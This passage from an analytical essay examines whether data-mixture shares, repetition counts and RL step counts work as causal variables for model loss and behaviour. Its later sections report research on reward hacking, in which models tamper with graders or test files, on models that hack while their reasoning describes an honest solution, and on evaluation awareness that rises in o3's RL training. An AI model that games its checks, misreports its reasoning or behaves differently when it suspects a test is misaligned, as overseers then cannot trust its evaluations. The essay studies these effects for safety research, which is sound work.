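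Suppose for simplicity that all $c_i$ and $b_i$ are 1, and ignore the shared skills. The best division then gives each source model capacity in proportion to the square root of its share of the data. With two sources, one that supplies 20% of the data gets a third of the capacity, so its loss is $3/N$. If it supplies 50%, it gets half the capacity and its loss falls to $2/N$. The improvement is $1/N$, which halves when the model doubles in size. The additive law would wrongly predict the same improvement at both sizes.

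The first source's loss also depends on how the rest of the mixture is divided. If the other 80% is split equally between two sources, the first source gets only 26% of the model's capacity, and its loss is $3.8/N$ rather than $3/N$. BiMix would predict no difference.

If competition for room were the whole story, the best training mixture would always match the mix of text the developer cares about, which contradicts experience. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term for the noise of learning from limited examples. They derive the full formula for a linear regression model that sees each example once:

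$$L_i \approx E_i + \frac{c_i}{x_i^{\,b_i}} + \frac{A_i}{(Dh_i)^{a_i}},$$

where $x_i$ is source $i$'s room under the best division, which depends on the shares and on $N$, and the last term is the noise. The noise term shifts the best mixture towards sources that are harder to learn. It depends on $Dh_i$, the absolute number of tokens from the source, so halving the share and doubling the length of training leaves it unchanged.

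### How well the laws fit

Dai and Zheng tested the laws on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. They fitted each law to some of the models and predicted the losses of the others.

| Law | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error | Fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, full formula | 1.5% | 0.034 | 85 |
| Dai and Zheng, without the noise term | 2.1% | 0.051 | 51 |
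| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 | 595 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 | 34 |
| RegMix | 6.5% | 0.136 | 289 |
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 | 323 |

The ranking depends partly on the error measure. The exponential law's relative error is more than twice BiMix's, but its absolute error is much lower. The small sample may also hurt the additive law, which has 35 constants per source to fit to fewer than 64 mixtures. The linear law comes from RegMix, but this comparison used RegMix's decision-tree version, so the table has no result for the linear equation.

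All 64 models had the same size and length of training, so these errors can't show whether mixture and scale interact. To test this, Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to small models and used it to choose a mixture for larger ones, going from 200 million parameters to 700 million in one experiment and from 122 million to 1 billion in another. Both times, the mixture adjusted for the larger scale led to a lower loss than the mixture that was best at the small scale, which supports an interaction. But in the second experiment, a mixture from the additive law did as well as the adjusted one. Shukor and colleagues had fitted that law to much larger runs, including some at the target scale.

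Shukor and colleagues tested the interaction more directly. Their "joint" law lets the mixture change the constants $A$ and $B$, so the benefit of a larger model or a longer run depends on the mixture. They fitted the joint and additive laws to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was 1.30% for the joint law and 1.39% for the additive one. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources, including GitHub (1.17% against 2.51%), and the joint law's lower average error came mostly from Wikipedia (2.09% against 4.45%). They used only five mixtures at the larger sizes, so this is weak evidence either way.

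The mixture could also change the exponents, which determine how fast the loss falls with scale. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) identifies conditions in a regression model under which combining two datasets gives a better exponent than either dataset alone. When Shukor and colleagues let the exponents vary with the mixture, the average error fell slightly for language and vision models and rose slightly for models trained on both text and images. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes an interaction between mixture and model size, and reports higher benchmark accuracy for the mixtures it recommends.

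A developer may not need to settle the question to choose a mixture. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments on text and images, mixtures chosen using the additive and joint laws performed about equally well. For four text sources, the additive law also predicted nearly the same best mixture whether the learning rate stayed constant or decayed during training, and no share changed by more than 2 percentage points. The best mixture can therefore stay nearly the same across some implementations even when the loss changes.

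### Equal proportions, unequal repetition

These laws assume that the supply of text never runs out. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when text runs out. They combined FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with a small, high-quality dataset, which was either WikiText (116.9 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles) or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They trained models of five sizes and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on new text similar to the small dataset.

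Suppose that 15% of the training data comes from WikiText. The full-length run of 3.74 billion tokens then includes 561 million WikiText tokens, or 4.8 passes over the dataset. A trial run of 234 million tokens includes only 35 million, or 0.3 passes, so it leaves out most of the articles even though the proportion is the same.

Zhou and colleagues fix this by shrinking the dataset in proportion to the run. A trial one-sixteenth as long uses only a sixteenth of WikiText, about 7.3 million tokens, so a 15% share again means 4.8 passes over the data, as in the full run.

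They searched for the best mixture in steps of 5 percentage points, at full length and at about 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of full length. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the best web share in the shortest trial and the best web share at full length.

| Model size | WikiText, repetition not matched | WikiText, matched | PubMed, repetition not matched | PubMed, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
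| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 30 | 50 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 65 | 10 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

For the largest model, the best mixture in full-length training was 15% WikiText and 85% web pages. The unmatched trial would have led to training on WikiText alone, and the matched trial to training on 5% WikiText.

Trials at several lengths can achieve similar accuracy without matching. Zhou and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best number of passes at each length and extended it to the full run. For the largest model on WikiText, the error fell to 9 percentage points with two lengths, 5 with three and 1 with four. One run at each of the four lengths uses 94% as many tokens in total as the full run, while the shortest run alone uses 6%. This method also relies on the repetition count, since it predicts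 the number of passes and converts it into a share.

Matching the number of passes does not make the trials fully equivalent. Every matched prediction in the table included too much web text, so another variable seems to matter too, probably the number of distinct tokens, which is 16 times smaller in the matched trial. The smallest model does best with about 24 passes over WikiText at full length, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sixteenth of the dataset is too little for it to learn from.

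Some of the results for the largest model are also odd. In the full-length runs, the losses for PubMed shares of 20%, 25% and 30% were 2.71, 2.91 and 2.73. Repeating ten configurations with three seeds each never moved the loss by more than 0.0085, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the jump. A run with a sixteenth of the tokens reached a lower loss (2.63) than the best full-length run. Something besides the mixture may have differed between these runs. The models with 124 to 757 million parameters show the same benefit from matching, so the main finding doesn't depend on the largest one.

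### Adding the repetition count to the model

If repetition is what the shares leave out, adding it to the coarse model should reduce the error. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested this with more than 2,000 training runs. They define the number of passes over a small source as

$$r = \frac{h\,D}{n},$$

where $h$ is the source's share, $D$ is the total number of training tokens and $n$ is the number of distinct tokens in the source. With a 20% share of German text in a run of 5 billion tokens, a model makes 20 passes over a German dataset of 50 million tokens but only one over a dataset of 1 billion.

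They report that a model starts to overfit after the same number of passes over the dataset, whether those passes result from a large share of the mixture, a long run or a small dataset. A valid macro-variable requires this agreement between implementations. However, the finding covers only when overfitting starts, and it must be qualified by model size because larger models overfitted sooner.

Their mixing law gives each further pass less value. A source with $n$ distinct tokens counts as

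$$n\Big(1 + r_1\big(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\Big)$$

tokens of fresh text, where the fitted constant $r_1$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Take two runs of 3.74 billion tokens with 15% Wikipedia text, one using all of WikiText and the other a sixteenth of it. Both models read 561 million Wikipedia tokens, in 4.8 passes and 76.8 passes. If $r_1$ is 10 (an invented value), these are worth 486 million and 80 million fresh tokens respectively. A coarse model with only the share and the length of the run has to make the same prediction for both.

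Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of their runs' training steps and predicted the second half. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, including repetition in the law raised the score from 0.78 to 0.95 for German and from 0.14 to 0.71 for quality-filtered web text. The scoring gave extra weight to runs with heavy repetition, which favours a law that accounts for it. When they instead predicted the largest model's results from those of smaller models, the score rose only from 0.59 to 0.65 for German and from 0.71 to 0.73 for mathematics. Including the repetition count therefore improves the variable much more for predicting across run lengths than across model sizes.

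For a fixed share and dataset, the equation also implies that the loss always falls as training continues, because the number of effective tokens never decreases. But in the runs with heavy repetition, the loss eventually rises. A different equation with the same variables could fix this mismatch.

Repetition also affects what a source should contain. Sedova and colleagues scored web pages for quality and used only the best ones as the small source. The top 1% contained 26 million tokens, so training had to repeat them often. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with a larger set from the top 10%. Early in training, a set from the top 5% had done best. A share of "high-quality text" therefore means little unless the quality threshold is stated, and changing the threshold also changes the number of passes. *InfoLaw* (2026) sorts web documents into six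 quality levels and finds that conventional scaling laws, which work well without repetition, break down when data is repeated.

### When the model sees the data

Even with equal amounts and equal repetition, the order of the data can change the result. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0.5. Each step on source A moves the weight 10% of the way towards 0, and each step on source B moves it 10% of the way towards 1. Ten steps on A followed by ten on B leave the weight at 0.71, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.29. Both runs use 50% of each source, so a prediction based only on the proportions must be off by at least 0.21 for one of them.

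Some developers deliberately change the mixture during training. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static mixtures from dynamic ones, which developers update in stages. A common rule for multilingual models raises each language's share of the available text to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to total 100%, so a higher "temperature" $T$ gives rare languages a larger share of the training data. One model in the survey, mmBERT, used temperatures of 1.43, 2 and 3.33 in turn. With only two languages, one that makes up 10% of the available text would supply 18%, then 25%, then 34% of the training data. A researcher who recorded only its average share over the run would miss these changes.

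The same documents can also have different effects in pretraining and in fine-tuning. If a specialised collection of 300 million tokens makes up 5% of a pretraining run of 200 billion tokens, the model sees it about 33 times, but the general text mixed in with it limits overfitting. A 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such a collection alone starts to overfit after about five passes. In experiments with chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs, models that saw the collection in both stages had a final loss 0.8% to 2.0% lower than models that saw it only in fine-tuning, and they forgot less of their general knowledge.

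Adding data later sometimes works better. One collection of 30 million tokens was more effective when added only in the last tenth of pretraining, because including it from the start repeated it too many times. These comparisons change the number of passes over the data along with the timing, so they don't isolate the effect of timing. They do show that a team can't combine pretraining and fine-tuning documents into one proportion and expect it to have a single effect.

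### From loss to behaviour

A source's share of the training data can predictably affect loss without predictably affecting a particular ability. Shukor and colleagues trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, varying only the proportions of the same seven sources. All four scored 78% or 79% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but they scored between 46% and 67% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The mixture chosen to minimise average loss over the seven sources scored 60% on BoolQ, while another, chosen to minimise loss on a dataset of instructions and answers, scored 67%. With one run per mixture, some of this variation is noise, but a law fitted to average loss would probably miss much of the difference.

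Behaviours such as flattery may be even harder to predict from data proportions, and measuring loss can't show which property of the data they depend on. In 2025, researchers reported that some unwanted effects depend on the absolute number of documents of a certain kind in the training data rather than their share of it.

A team could test whether a model's flattery depends on the share or the number of flattering conversations in its fine-tuning data. It could train one model on 1,000 flattering conversations out of 10,000, another on 10,000 out of 100,000, and a third on 1,000 out of 100,000. If the share is the cause, the first two models should flatter users equally often and the third less. If the number is the cause, the first and third should match. The longer runs also involve more updates, so the team would need controls with the same number of updates. Another run could repeat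 100 distinct flattering conversations ten times each to check whether repetition matters.

### When a share can serve as a cause

A source's share of the training data is a valid causal variable for the loss on a given kind of text if the team fixes the model size, the total number of tokens, the documents in each source, their order and the stage of training. The team must also state which other sources shrink when the share grows. Under these conditions, the mixing laws predict the loss for new mixtures to within a few per cent.

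When the length of the run changes and a source is small enough to repeat, the share is not a valid variable on its own, and the coarse model also needs the number of passes and the total number of tokens. Good evidence supports this fix for loss on the repeated source in models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, though it failed for the smallest model in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. When the model size changes, an additive law may still be good enough for choosing a mixture, but the team should check the recommended shares at two sizes before relying on them at a third.

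Pretraining and fine-tuning shares should be separate variables. Before treating a share as the cause of a specific behaviour, a team should compare runs with equal shares and different counts.

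## Case: number of RL steps

Setting the number of RL steps to 2,000 fixes how many times the optimiser updates the policy, if the program counts each weight update as a step. It does not determine the learning rate, the number and length of the answers in each update, how many answers respond to the same prompt, or which tasks the prompts come from.

The number of answers and the compute used in one RL step can vary a lot even within one study. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly on maths problems for more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). In most of their runs, a step used 768 answers, 16 for each of 48 prompts, and the first 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, or 1.5 per step. Their longest run used 2,048 answers per step and took 100,000 GPU-hours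 for 7,400 steps, or about 13.5 per step. The larger batch accounts for a factor of 2.7 of this increase, and longer answers probably account for some of the rest.

The number of RL steps also doesn't determine how outdated the training answers are. In one set-up that Khatri and colleagues tested, the policy answers 384 prompts in one go and the trainer makes eight updates from those answers, so the last update uses answers from a policy seven updates old. In another, the generators receive new weights after every update and use them to continue half-written answers. Eight steps mean eight updates in both set-ups, but the training answers are fresher in the second.

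### Stopping early or planning a short run

A team can carry out $\mathrm{do}(N = 1{,}000)$ by planning a run of 1,000 steps or by halting a longer run at step 1,000. The two are equivalent only if nothing in the training program depends on the planned length, but many programs gradually lower the learning rate until the planned end.

On the parabola with curvature 1, each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In this example, $\eta$ falls linearly from 0.1 towards zero over the planned length of the run. A run planned for 10 steps uses learning rates of 0.10, 0.09 and so on down to 0.01, and leaves 57% of the original error. If a run is planned for 100 steps but stopped after 10, its learning rate has only fallen to 0.091, and 37% of the error is left. Any single forecast for "10 steps" is therefore off by at least about 10 percentage points for at least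 one of these runs.

With noisy gradients, the halted run can be the worse one. If each gradient has a random error of variance $\sigma^2$, a long run at a constant learning rate ends up fluctuating around the minimum with variance

$$\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,\sigma^2.$$

This is about 5% of $\sigma^2$ at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.5% at 0.01. A run halted while the learning rate is still high has larger fluctuations than one that reaches its planned end, because they have not had time to settle.

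Khatri and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 100 steps and then kept it constant, so a run stopped at step 3,000 is the same as one planned for 3,000 steps. One long run can therefore give the result for every shorter length. But the points on its curve share a seed and a data order, so 75 evaluations along one run can't replace several runs.

The best step to stop at also depends on which outcome is measured. *RecurSE* (2026) reports training a model to judge answers against a list of criteria. The model's judging accuracy was highest at a late checkpoint, around step 200, while a measure that also covered its ability to check judgements peaked near step 130.

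### Curves of performance against compute

To forecast long runs from short ones, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the pass rate $R$, the share of answers to new maths problems that are correct. Its input is compute $C$, in GPU-hours:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. This is a coarse causal model with one cause and one effect.

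For the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the predicted curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise. The accurate prediction is good evidence for the equation but little evidence that the number of RL steps is a valid causal variable, because the predicted half of the run used the same implementation as the fitted half.

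A short run may not be enough to estimate a recipe's ceiling, $A$. In an invented example, two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30. One has $A = 0.60$, $B = 2$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 2{,}500$, and the other has $A = 0.70$, $B = 1.6$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 3{,}440$. Their pass rates differ by 0.006 at 1,250 GPU-hours, not at all at 2,500 and by 0.018 at 5,000, all within the noise. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the difference is almost 0.10.

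*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives this as a reason to fit a straight line in $\log C$ to runs that stop well before the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both the sigmoid and the straight line fitted the observed runs with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the observed compute in maths but less reliable in coding and planning.

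Performance at a given amount of RL compute also depends on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares models with different pretraining at the same RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after RL, with correlations between loss and performance of −0.93 to −0.99. A compute curve is therefore specific to the starting model as well as the training recipe.

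The choice of outcome can matter as much as the choice of input. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted curves to the performance of agents in two game environments and extrapolated them to up to 100 times the compute. Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than the average reward per game.

### Ceiling and speed

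The sigmoid shows exactly when the progress of different recipes can be measured on a common scale. If two recipes differ only in $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, one runs slower than the other, and the ratio $C/C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ predicts the performance of both. If they also differ in $B$, $(C/C_{\mathrm{mid}})^B$ predicts it instead. But if they differ in the ceiling $A$, no conversion of steps, samples or compute can work, because a recipe with a ceiling of 0.61 never reaches 0.64.

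The table shows how the ceiling and the speed changed when Khatri and colleagues altered parts of their recipe. The "full recipe" combines the best options they found.

| Change | Fitted ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (from 8 billion parameters to a 17B×16 mixture-of-experts model) | 0.610 to 0.710 | Passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its compute |
| Longer answers (from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower |
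| Larger batch (from 768 to 2,048 answers) | 0.610 to 0.645 | Slower |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer, early recipe | 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Less precise arithmetic in the last layer, full recipe | Within noise | Little change |
| Older loss function (DAPO), full recipe | Within noise | Slower |
| 8, 24 or 32 answers per prompt instead of 16, same total batch | 0.610 to between 0.585 and 0.595 | Little change |

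The number of answers per prompt is nearly an irrelevant detail. With a fixed batch size, using 8 answers per prompt instead of 32 quadruples the number of prompts per step, but the curves were nearly the same. Khatri and colleagues expect clearer differences at much larger batch sizes.

Whether a design choice affects the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the early recipe. Removing it from the full recipe made almost no difference for the same model, but it mattered again for the larger model. A coarse causal model that assigns each design choice a fixed effect on the ceiling would therefore be wrong.

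Khatri and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the method for generating answers during training affects. In their abstract, they list it among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they call it one of the few that shift the ceiling. When they compared methods directly, they found similar ceilings and a large difference in speed, which fits the abstract better.

Dividing by $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ also doesn't let a team predict how an untried recipe will perform, because the team has to estimate $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ by fitting the run's performance curve. $C/C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ therefore partly encodes the outcome it is supposed to predict. The team can still use it to extrapolate a run that it has already observed for a while.

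### Steps, samples and compute as rival variables

A team could measure the length of RL in steps, answers or GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues' runs with different batch sizes allow a rough comparison of these measures. The GPU-hours and ceilings below come from their fits. The steps and answers are estimates based on 1.5 GPU-hours per step for the smaller batch and 13.5 for the larger one.

| | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 | Ratio |
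|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours to reach half the gain | 2,542 | 10,909 | 4.3 |
| Steps to reach half the gain | About 1,700 | About 800 | 0.5 |
| Answers to reach half the gain | About 1.3 million | About 1.7 million | 1.3 |
| Fitted ceiling | 0.610 | 0.645 | – |

The larger batch appears twice as fast when measured in steps but four times slower when measured in compute. The number of answers is the closest of the three to a common measure of progress, although the estimate assumes that each step uses the same amount of compute throughout a run. Compute is the hardest to compare across setups, because faster processors or better software reduce GPU-hours without changing what the policy learns.

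None of the three measures removes the difference in ceilings, so the batch size with the higher pass rate can change as compute increases. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30 (an invented value), the fitted curves give 0.60 for the smaller batch and 0.53 for the larger one after 16,000 GPU-hours, but 0.61 and 0.64 after 100,000 GPU-hours.

For theorem proving, the number of model generations may be another suitable measure of training progress. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses it as the input to the same sigmoid, fitted to the cumulative share of training problems solved. The fitted ceiling changed by only about 1% when the researchers dropped data. But a cumulative share can't fall, so the curve wouldn't show whether the policy had forgotten how to solve earlier problems.

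In runs by Khatri and colleagues, the number of steps predicted the policy's entropy well across batch sizes but was a poor predictor of performance. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It fell along nearly identical paths per step at batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, even though the larger batch gave much better results on other maths tests.

### Evaluation awareness during RL

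Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) traces it through part of the RL training of o3, a reasoning model. This RL stage aimed to improve capabilities and came before any alignment training. The paper follows up an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

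Over this stage, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests. "Metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, increased on both. The effect of additional RL therefore depends on the definition of the behaviour and on the test, even within one run.

Whether evaluation awareness rises also depends on the incentives in the prompt. In one test, the prompt states that the model is being evaluated and that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. Evaluation awareness rose significantly in this test, but not in a version where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since metagaming increased in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

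Later training changed the metagaming rate in different directions on different tests. Between the end of this RL stage and deployment, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on a test about falsifying logs, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on the test with the score threshold. On an impossible coding task, it fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI has not yet established whether the large drop reflects a real change in the model's motives or only in what it writes down.

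Words can change meaning over thousands of RL steps, which makes such a behaviour harder to measure. As RL continued, o3 used "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often, and increasingly used them to mean oversight or grading outside the scenario. A keyword count would therefore measure different things at different checkpoints.

Two other studies suggest that models focus more on reward as RL progresses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned models on documents to teach them what graders and other authorities wanted. A late checkpoint from o3's RL training generally reasoned about this information more than an early one did, and it reasoned almost only about what the grader wanted. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as RL progressed.

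Comparing two versions of the open model OLMo comes closer to an intervention on the length of RL training. OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 have the same base model, earlier training stages and RL data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RL, and its rate of evaluation awareness is nearly twice as high. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) tested ten RL checkpoints of OLMo 3.1, from step 50 to step 2,300, on 444 harmful or adversarial prompts.

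On average, evaluation awareness rose by a factor of 1.5, but not steadily. It rose and fell at roughly the same points across five benchmarks, which suggests some shared property of the policy was changing. A smooth function of the number of steps would miss these rises and falls. Since all the checkpoints come from one run, another seed might peak at different steps.

The stages before RL also had large effects on evaluation awareness. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raised it, and direct preference optimisation then sharply reduced it. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared training answers to the same safety prompts, they found evaluation awareness in 21% of the fine-tuning answers and 8% of the preferred answers used in direct preference optimisation. So the effect of "2,300 steps of RL" on evaluation awareness is well defined only if the starting checkpoint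 is specified.

### When models learn to hack

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task, and the step at which it begins can depend on earlier training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles. The models could earn reward either by finding a correct expression or by tampering with the files that defined and checked the puzzle. Only two of eight models learned to hack from RL alone. After fine-tuning on about 15,600 example answers, 1.2% of which contained hacks, several of the other models began to hack within about 100 RL steps.

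The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples each, with hacks in 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples and the same training budget. Hacking began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. For one model, all three versions eventually hacked about 80% of the time, so the share of examples with hacks affected only how quickly the model reached that rate. For another, the 5% version levelled off at 19%, compared with 45% to 52% for the other two.

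Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the share of contaminated examples. But the dataset is fixed at 2,000 examples, so the number of contaminated examples rises with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the count. Claims about data mixtures have the same problem.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in the company's RL environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the possible hacks.

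Their control runs, which used the same RL set-up but disabled the hacks, help to separate the effect of hacking from the effect of more RL steps. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model became significantly more misaligned when hacking was possible, so the RL steps alone don't explain the change. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model is less clear, because it also became slightly more misaligned in its control run. The synthetic documents had already increased the larger model's misalignment before RL began.

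Golechha and colleagues usually tested each model at a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, not at a fixed step. That makes sense because models learned to hack at different times, some never did, and one learned and then stopped. But it means most of their results can't show how misalignment develops between the onset of hacking and its peak.

A better test would compare runs both by step count and by steps since hacking began. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hacking begins at step 100 in one run and at step 300 in another. At step 400, the misalignment rates are 12% and 4%, but 100 steps after hacking begins, the rate is 4% in both runs. Any single forecast for step 400 would be off by at least 4 percentage points for one of the runs, while a forecast of 4% for 100 steps after onset would be right for both. Varying the contamination of earlier fine-tuning data could shift the onset,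 although the contamination might also affect misalignment directly.

### Is the hacking rate a better variable?

Models with similar hacking rates can hack in different ways. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen example hacks cheated on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the check. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with RL alone cheated on 61%, always by changing the target number to one it could reach. If both had cheated equally often, the hacking rate would not have distinguished attacking the evaluator from altering the problem.

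The hacking rate also depends on the prompt. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used fine-tuning instead of RL and tested models on exploits that were not in the training data. Fine-tuned Qwen models hacked more only when the prompt asked them to, while GPT-OSS models hacked more whether or not it did.

Misalignment varied even between runs of the same procedure. After Golechha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model learned to hack, it gave misaligned answers 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with another on a test about framing a colleague. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, their 32-billion-parameter model more often hacked while its written reasoning described an honest solution. They saw more misalignment without the penalty.

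*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, reports frequent hacking with almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks, without synthetic documents or a KL penalty. Both models scored close to zero on the misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, which it had also sometimes failed before training.

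The instructions during training might explain some of these differences. Yudelson and Ivanov list "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that it isn't disobeying when it hacks, among the methods that reduced misalignment at Anthropic. If this method reduces misalignment but leaves the hacking rate high, then the same hacking rate can accompany different levels of misalignment, because the same behaviour generalises differently under different instructions.

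Attempts to find this effect elsewhere have been inconclusive. In the UK replication, the prompt that asked for hacks led to the *highest* average misalignment, but Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars are too wide to conclude much. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling a model that was already hacking never to hack. Its hacking rate dropped briefly and then recovered, while its misalignment scores hardly changed. The model seemed to ignore the instruction, so this may not be a fair test of the instruction's effect.

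### Replacing the clock with a training state

If runs pass through similar stages at different speeds, a run's current stage may be a better predictor than its step count. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) infers such stages with a hidden Markov model. It represents each checkpoint as a short list of measurements, such as statistics of its weights. In this model, a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each state tends to produce certain measurements, and the next state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model to many runs gives each run a path through the states, which researchers can relate to the run's final results.

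In causal terms, the hidden state is a macro-variable and the fitted model supplies the state map. The assumption about the next state is close to the dynamic consistency that Méloux and colleagues require, since checkpoints with the same label should have the same future. But the model is fitted to observed runs, so the method doesn't test whether two checkpoints with the same label would behave alike under new training.

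van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to their pretraining runs. Within each model size, changes of state mostly happened around the same step for every seed, so the step count was already a good guide to the state. The exceptions were the two outlier runs at the largest size, which followed different paths. A hidden state would thus be most useful for the runs in which the clock fails. Paths from smaller models also helped to predict those of larger ones, though these results concern pretraining, and RL may be less regular.

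Entropy is a simpler candidate that researchers can measure directly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) comes close to testing it. The researchers trained a policy with a reward based on its own token probabilities, then ran 40 steps of ordinary RL from the checkpoints at steps 50 and 105. The earlier checkpoint had an entropy of about 0.8 and wrote about 10 reasoning tokens, while the later one had an entropy of 0.13 and wrote about 4. The two runs reached nearly equal best accuracies after the switch, at 0.146 and 0.142.

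With a different starting reward, the policy from the later checkpoint reached 0.139 and then fell to 0.129. This suggests that a policy's history may sometimes matter, although a difference this small could be seed noise. Khatri and colleagues' runs had the same entropy but different performance. Together, these results are evidence against replacing the step count with entropy.

### Where the step count holds

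The number of RL steps is a valid causal variable for average performance on problems like those in training, within one stable recipe. This requires the team to keep the starting checkpoint, batch size, answer length, task mix, reward, loss function, KL penalty and method of generating answers the same. The team also has to either keep the learning rate constant after the warm-up or treat the planned run length and the stopping step as separate variables. Under these conditions, forecasts for up to twice the observed run length are reasonable in maths, but forecasts in coding and planning call for more caution.

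If the batch size changes, the number of answers is probably a better measure of training progress than the number of steps, though the evidence is one rough comparison. Compute is the natural variable for a budget, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. When a change moves the ceiling, the coarse model must include that change as a separate cause, because no measure of training progress can account for it.

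For evaluation awareness and misalignment, the step count is only a label for checkpoints within a run until several seeds show the same pattern. Anyone claiming that reward hacking causes misalignment should specify the kind of hack, the training instructions, the KL penalty and the base model. They should also compare the run with hacking to an equally long one in which hacking was impossible.

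## Deciding whether to accept, narrow, split or reject a variable

The penalty coefficient, the share of a data source and the number of RL steps all predict some outcomes well under some conditions. Whether they predict well enough depends on how a team will use the predictions. With a forecast of the flattery rate that is off by 5 percentage points, a team can distinguish a rate of 10% from 60%, but not from 12%. A team therefore needs a tolerance, which is the largest abstraction error it can accept for a stated use.

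### Setting the tolerance from the use

Suppose a company won't release a model that flatters users more than 15% of the time, and its coarse model forecasts 9%. The tolerance is then 6 percentage points, which the company should compare with the worst-case error or with the probability of an error that large. Now suppose someone claims that a stronger penalty would have cut a particular model's flattery from 40% to 25%. The 40% was observed, so only the 25% can be wrong, and the penalty would still have helped if that estimate is off by less than 15 points.

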